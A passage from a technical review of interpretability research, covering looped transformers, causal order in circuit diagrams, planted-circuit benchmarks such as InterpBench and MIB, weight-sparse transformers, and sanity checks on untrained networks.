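The timing of the computation also affects which route the network chooses. The network tends to choose shorter routes, but its path activations don't represent a route's length. Activation spreads only a few squares at a time, so the two ends of a shorter route usually meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing effect to make the network take the longer of two routes. A graph that merged the time steps could not represent this cause of the choice.

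The competition between routes also shows why settled values can be an incomplete explanation. Two units that switch each other off can settle with either one on, so explaining the outcome requires the history of the run. On a level with two equally good routes, both routes began with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the two directions left both routes active.

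In other tests, erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3%. Changing the activations for box and agent movements made the network take a different move in 88.1% of attempts. These results establish where the plan is and that it controls the moves, but they don't establish how the plan grows.

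The evidence that paths grow from both ends comes mostly from the weights and from watching activations spread, but one intervention supports it directly. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and strengthening the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of connection in four other trained networks. They call their account partial and could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

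### Transformers that repeat their layers

Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times within a forward pass. A four-layer block that runs eight times unrolls into a 32-layer network with repeated weights. Each pass through the block can look like one step of an algorithm, but it may not be one.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a task with known intermediate steps. The model reads the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then must name the node a given number of hops from a starting point. The researchers trained linear probes to find the first layer at which each node along the way became readable.

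| Model, on four-hop problems | When the nodes became readable |
|---|---|
| Four layers, looped eight times | One after another, with the answer by layer 16 |
| Ordinary 32-layer model | None beyond the start in the first 25 layers, then all of them between layers 26 and 30 |
| Ordinary 32-layer model with extra supervision at layers 8, 16 and 24 | One after another, at uneven intervals |

These networks solve the same task with the same number of layer operations but show very different sequences. The probes may exaggerate the difference because they detect only linearly encoded information. The ordinary model could be following the links earlier but encoding the results nonlinearly.

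Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the looped model uses its intermediate results. Partway through, they replaced its state with the state from a prompt that had the same cycle but a different starting node, then let the remaining passes finish. They conclude that the model relies on the sequence for its answer. The swap tests whether later passes build on the earlier state, but not which part of it they use.

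The correct answer doesn't show the direction of the walk either, because in a cycle of 16 nodes, 15 hops forward lead to the same node as one hop back. The one looped model checked for direction walked forwards even when the backward route was shorter. The number of hops per pass varied between models, depending on how many passes each model had.

The pace can vary within a single model too. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers on a similar task and decoded an answer after every pass. In one model, some walks advanced mainly one node per pass and others mainly two. Once a walk reached the right answer, it generally stayed there on later passes.

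The researchers then showed that the state entering a pass can determine what the shared weights do on that pass. They trained a linear layer to adjust that state and left the model unchanged. One adjustment made the next pass advance one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it. Another made the pass advance two nodes in 98.2% of cases. An arrow in a merged graph can therefore stand for different operations on different passes.

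Attention provides part of this control. Suppose one run is at node C, which leads to D in its graph. A second run is at node A, which leads to B in its own graph, where C leads to E. If the second run receives only the first run's attention pattern, it should look up its own entry for C and answer E. If it receives the attention head's whole output, it should answer D. The small models gave the predicted answers in 77.8% and 80.9% of cases, respectively. In Ouro, a looped language model that the researchers had lightly fine-tuned, the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

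This experiment separates where a head attends from what it reads there, a distinction that graphs with frozen attention can't test. But the runs in the small models used the trained adjustment, which could push a model into states that rarely occur normally. Wu and colleagues found that training the underlying model differently changed which steps an adjustment could produce. This suggests that the adjustments select abilities the model already has, but it doesn't show that the model selects them the same way without an adjustment.

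Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four larger looped language models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They found that in three of them, each layer approaches its own fixed state as the passes continue, so the model comes to repeat the same cycle of states on every pass. Within a pass, the layers often go through stages like those of an ordinary transformer, with next-token predictions improving towards the end.

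The order of layers around such a cycle is real, but once the cycle has settled, further passes repeat the same transformations. An unrolled diagram would be exact, but a reader could mistake 20 passes for 20 successive stages of reasoning. The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting. Its stages repeated over the number of passes used in training but changed when the researchers ran it for longer.

Blayney and colleagues tested the role of stability by training small models that differed in ρ, the fraction of the state that carries over directly from one pass to the next. With ρ = 0.25, the stages stayed the same for up to 128 passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the number of passes used in training. Similarly, the two-unit loop settles when each unit passes on half of its value, but if each passes on all of it, the equations become x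 = 1 + y and y = 1 + x, and both values grow without limit.

This experiment shows what keeps the stages stable, but the evidence for the stages comes from measuring attention and from decoding, which don't identify the steps behind a particular answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such steps in Huginn, one of the models that settle. They tracked how highly the model ranked intermediate and final results as it looped, and found only limited evidence of a readable chain of reasoning. Their readings also depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method, so an order of steps that appears with only one decoder may be an artifact of that decoder.

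### Generated text as a loop

Each forward pass of a language model is acyclic, but generating text also creates a loop, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Chattopadhyay and colleagues pointed out that when outputs become inputs, the inputs cause one another, which breaks an assumption of their attribution method for feedforward networks.

Suppose a prompt contains a number p, which is 0 or 1. The model first writes a token t₁ that copies p, then a token t₂ that copies t₁. An attribution graph for t₂ treats t₁ as part of the input and attributes t₂ entirely to t₁. If a researcher changes p but leaves t₁ as written, t₂ stays the same. If the researcher changes p and the model writes both tokens again, t₂ changes. So p completely determines t₂, but only through t₁.

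A graph for t₂ can include internal features at earlier positions, since attention reads from them. But it omits the arrow from the model's output at one position to the token at the next. For example, when a model writes out the steps of a sum, a graph of the final answer may end at a digit the model wrote earlier, without showing why the model wrote it.

A separate graph for the earlier token can supply the missing part. Joining the computations for successive tokens unrolls the loop. The joined graph is acyclic, and it is exact if it includes the rule that chose each token and any random numbers the rule used. But an analyst can't simply multiply the influences along this graph. A small change inside the model usually leaves the chosen token the same, so it has no effect through that token. Occasionally it changes the token, which may change everything after it.

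A researcher who intervenes partway through a response also has to decide whether to keep the rest of the text or let the model rewrite it. Keeping the text measures the effect within one forward pass, while rewriting it includes effects that pass through the loop from the model's output back to its input.

The Sokoban network is part of a similar loop, which runs through the game. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation, and that training rewards this behaviour. A graph of one such move could show which activations produced it, but the move's benefit comes from the planning the network does during the moves that follow.

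## Tests on known circuits and on untrained networks

Dhawan could measure the true effect of every type of connection in the fly vision model, but for most trained networks nobody has a correct answer to check a method against. Researchers can instead build a network that contains a known circuit and check whether the method recovers it. They can also run the method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and check whether the method still reports a mechanism.

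| Result | What it shows about components | What it shows about order |
|---|---|---|
| The method recovers a planted circuit | It can find the parts that matter | It can find which parts feed which, provided its edges are right as well as its nodes |
| The method gets a planted circuit wrong | It misses parts or adds idle ones | Extra edges between real parts are invented steps, and missing edges are erased ones |
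| The method does equally well on an untrained network | A high score is not evidence that training produced these parts | A tidy sequence is not evidence of learned steps, though the influences in it may be real |
| The method finds much less in an untrained network | The finding depends on training | Interventions still have to show that the parts act in sequence |

An untrained network still has causal structure, because its layers feed one another just as a trained network's do. A method that finds influences in it may therefore be correct, but it would be a mistake to present those influences as a mechanism the network learned.

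### Planting a circuit

Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of attention heads and MLPs, so every step has a known place in the network. Tracr produced the tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of characters that are "x".

Compiled weights look unlike those of trained models, so a method could succeed on one kind and fail on the other. InterpBench, a collection of transformers, addresses this. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how the InterpBench developers trained new transformers to preserve a compiled program's computation and circuit, with weights closer to those of ordinary models. The training swaps activations between runs, as in causal abstraction, and rewards the network when a swap has the effect the program predicts. It also penalises any effect from swapping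 parts outside the planted circuit. When the researchers applied the procedure to 30 further candidates, only 8 passed their check.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted the edges that three methods missed or wrongly added on 16 InterpBench cases. All three missed more edges than they wrongly added, with missed edges making up 72% of the errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and about 81% for the paper's own method. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges per case, which implies that it wrongly added about 0.55.

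The balance between missed and falsely added edges depends partly on the cutoff, since a more lenient one would miss fewer edges and add more false ones. Missing even one edge can also greatly affect the recovered order. If the planted chain has four edges and a method finds three, it has recovered 75% of the edges but no complete route from input to output.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares circuit discovery methods on the same models, tasks and altered prompts. For each method, they build circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and measure the faithfulness f of each one. If k is the fraction of edges kept, the two main scores are

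CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, measures how far circuits are from matching the full model, so 0 is best. If the right answer's lead over the wrong answer were twice as large in every circuit as in the full model, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1. A circuit can exceed the full model in this way by leaving out parts that reduce the lead.

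Both scores depend only on outputs. To test the edges directly, Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a planted circuit for IOI and calculated each method's AUROC for ranking the circuit's edges above the rest. The table compares these AUROCs with CMD on IOI in two ordinary models.

| Method | Ablation used to find the circuit | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD (lower is better) |
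|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | Counterfactual | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP | Mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP | Optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | Counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned masks | Counterfactual | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
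| Information flow routes | None | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

A method can match the model's output well without finding the planted edges. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but ranked the planted edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing several. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening on the model, did as well on the planted circuit as one version of EAP-IG but was barely better than random on Qwen.

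Results for different types of ablation split the same way. With EAP, counterfactual ablation gave a much better CMD on GPT-2 small than mean or optimal ablation did, but a slightly worse AUROC on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected the advantage in CMD because they also used counterfactual ablation to evaluate every circuit.

Small differences in AUROC mean little here because they come from one planted circuit. Random rankings should average 0.5, but the three we tested averaged 0.44.

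Later methods have improved the output-based scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a shared task built on the benchmark. One entry, which discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts, reached a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI in all four models. Another entry averaged the scores of four methods and had the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43.

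The entry most relevant to causal order scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its CMD was 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen and 0.54 on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, not far below random. None of the new entries had a score on the planted circuit, so the gains don't show that the methods got better at finding the right connections.

A circuit can also have a high CPR and still match the model poorly. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two newer methods on twelve combinations of model and task. The method with the higher CPR scored higher mostly because its circuits overshot the full model, and its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the other.

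### Whether the planted circuit is the right answer

Critics object that these tests assume a network has a unique, correct circuit. Méloux and colleagues argue that such a circuit is often ill-defined, which undermines claims to have recovered the "ground truth". If two circuits explain a network equally well but the benchmark lists only one, it penalizes a method for returning the other. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* also acknowledges that there is no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers.

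InterpBench partly avoids the objection, because its training suppresses the influence of everything outside the planted circuit. But the same training also removes the backup heads and parallel contributions that make real networks hard to explain. Success on InterpBench therefore shows that a method can recover a sequence when the network contains little else. Even a compiled network may lack a single correct list of edges. In the "x" example, the edge that carries token positions belonged in the circuit under one type of ablation but not under another.

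*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that whether a circuit explanation is unique depends on the tests as well as on the network. Its example is an OR gate whose two inputs, A and B, both copy the network's input X. Circuits with only A, only B or both all reproduce the output, and preferring the smallest still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

Suppose a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in both tests. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right ones in a large network, where redundant routes may matter only in certain contexts, is an unsolved problem.

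Planted circuits are most useful for revealing specific faults. For example, the correct number of steps in the hand-built XOR-and-AND network was known, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes how a transcoder can replace such a multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps. That counts as an erased step whether or not real circuits are unique.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

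Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to find, without deciding in advance what they will be. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then learned a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the model accurate. At the same task accuracy, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar overall performance.

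One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Neurons in the first MLP produce one signal that a token is a quotation mark and another for which kind it is. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The order is plausible because the head depends on both signals, and the circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 edges.

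Gao and colleagues tested the circuits with two kinds of ablation. Replacing every node outside a circuit with its average value preserved performance on the task, while replacing only the nodes inside it severely damaged performance. These results show that a circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task, but not that it is unique. The two IOI sheaves that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would pass both tests, although they share only 96 edges.

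A successful prediction gives better evidence of order. In a second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, one head averages a signal for open brackets over the text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model miss a closing bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

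Even here, the diagram leaves out steps that the model takes. A layer-3 head seemed to amplify the nesting signal from layer 2, so the researchers removed the head and scaled up the layer-2 signal instead. They also bypassed a final MLP by rescaling its input. They report both changes and checked that little was lost.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with their average values is a weak test. A stricter standard, causal scrubbing, would let researchers replace an irrelevant node with any value it takes in training and swap any two values that supposedly mean the same thing. Their circuits do not fully meet this standard. They still prefer averages to swapping activations between paired prompts because, in a task where both prompts use the same variable name, swaps would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

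A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found more serious problems with the pruning. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The pruned model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of the sensible "he" and "she". Pruning found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task. The method did distinguish the two tasks, but it also produced a compact circuit for a behaviour the model had never learned.

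Pruning could also change how the remaining parts worked. One head attended strongly to the name in the original model, but in the pruned model it attended evenly to every token and relied on nodes that were active mainly on names. A diagram of the pruned model would therefore omit the step in which the original model finds the name.

The replication also pruned a model 100 times on a simplified IOI task in which the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit can solve this task by using the first name's gender, or by using the second name's gender and giving the opposite pronoun. Of the 77 runs that reached the target accuracy, many produced circuits that failed completely when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on those prompts, so it could not have been using these circuits.

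Normalisation caused part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the activations, so the final normalisation scales them up more, which lets a few nodes do work that the original model spreads over many. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. This supports the criticism that a method picks one chain where many run in parallel.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Most come from zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used, but the replication suggests that mean ablation might have been more faithful. One commenter proposed ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, to prevent pruning from selecting for errors that cancel out.

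Redundancy can persist even in networks built for this kind of research. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. Fourteen of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's behaviour, but ablation cut the probability of the right word at least fivefold for only 11. On some of the remaining prompts, the circuit alone gave the right prediction, but much of that prediction remained after ablation, which suggests that other routes supported the same word.

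### Methods applied to untrained networks

Tests on random networks became well known in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels a classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards. The maps from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. Maps made from plain gradients did change. Saliency maps don't show a network's internal steps, so the experiment tested which inputs the methods highlighted, not the order of processing.

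*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a general statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses reported brain activity related to the photographs, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The test runs the same interpretability method on the trained network and on B random versions of it, then calculates

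p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to reject chance at the usual 5% level.

The paper tested this with probes, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions of BERT, though later layers did increasingly well relative to the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

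A third experiment used the activations of Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the final trained layers gave clearly better predictions than the random ones.

A probe may read a property at layer 3 that the network did not compute there, because the property was already present in the token vectors. Comparing each layer with the same layer in a randomly initialized network isolates what training added, which matters for claims about the order of computation.

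Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, another language model wrote explanations of 100 features, then used those explanations to judge where each feature was active. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. A control that gave each token new random values every time it appeared scored near chance.

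One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose the input is x = Dz + noise, where z contains a few active features and D mixes them together. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The same features are still present but mixed differently, so an autoencoder can find them again. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations sparser, but did not determine which effect mattered more. On this account, the autoencoder describes the random network correctly, and the only error is inferring that the features reflect learned computation.

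In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if the model builds more abstract features from simpler ones. Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. This difference, which the usual scores didn't capture, is the result most relevant to order. It shows that the progression across layers depends on training, although the measure doesn't show which earlier features produce which later ones.

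These methods don't always give misleading results on random networks. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. But tests based on interventions can also give misleading results. For example, flexible maps aligned an algorithm with untrained language models.

### Statistical tests of circuits

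Shi and colleagues applied hypothesis testing to circuits in 2024. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis and measures how surprising the data would be if it were true. Their main tests checked three properties:

- **Preservation.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. Rejecting it counts against the circuit.
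- **Localisation.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's output is independent of the full model's output. Rejecting it means that some of the behaviour lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that removing an edge from the circuit matters no more than removing an irrelevant edge added to it at random. Rejecting it supports keeping the edge.

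A circuit passes the first two tests by default, so it can pass because there were too few prompts to expose its faults. Shi and colleagues also used more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits. They examined six published circuits and found that those built into synthetic models fitted the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained models did so to varying degrees.

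Méloux and colleagues point out that these tests evaluate a fixed circuit, not the stability of the procedure that found it. This matters because a search can try an enormous number of subgraphs. The 30-node circuit for the nonsense task would easily beat random sets of 30 nodes, because pruning had selected its nodes for that task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole search again on a random network, so that the original circuit is compared with one found by the same search.

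A circuit could beat both random subgraphs and random networks because it has the right components, even if some of its edges are wrong. Testing the order requires a null hypothesis about the edges. For example, researchers could keep a circuit's components, redraw its edges at random from earlier layers to later ones, and check whether the original edges reproduce the model's behaviour better. If the redrawn circuits did just as well, the faithfulness score would not support the order shown in the diagram.
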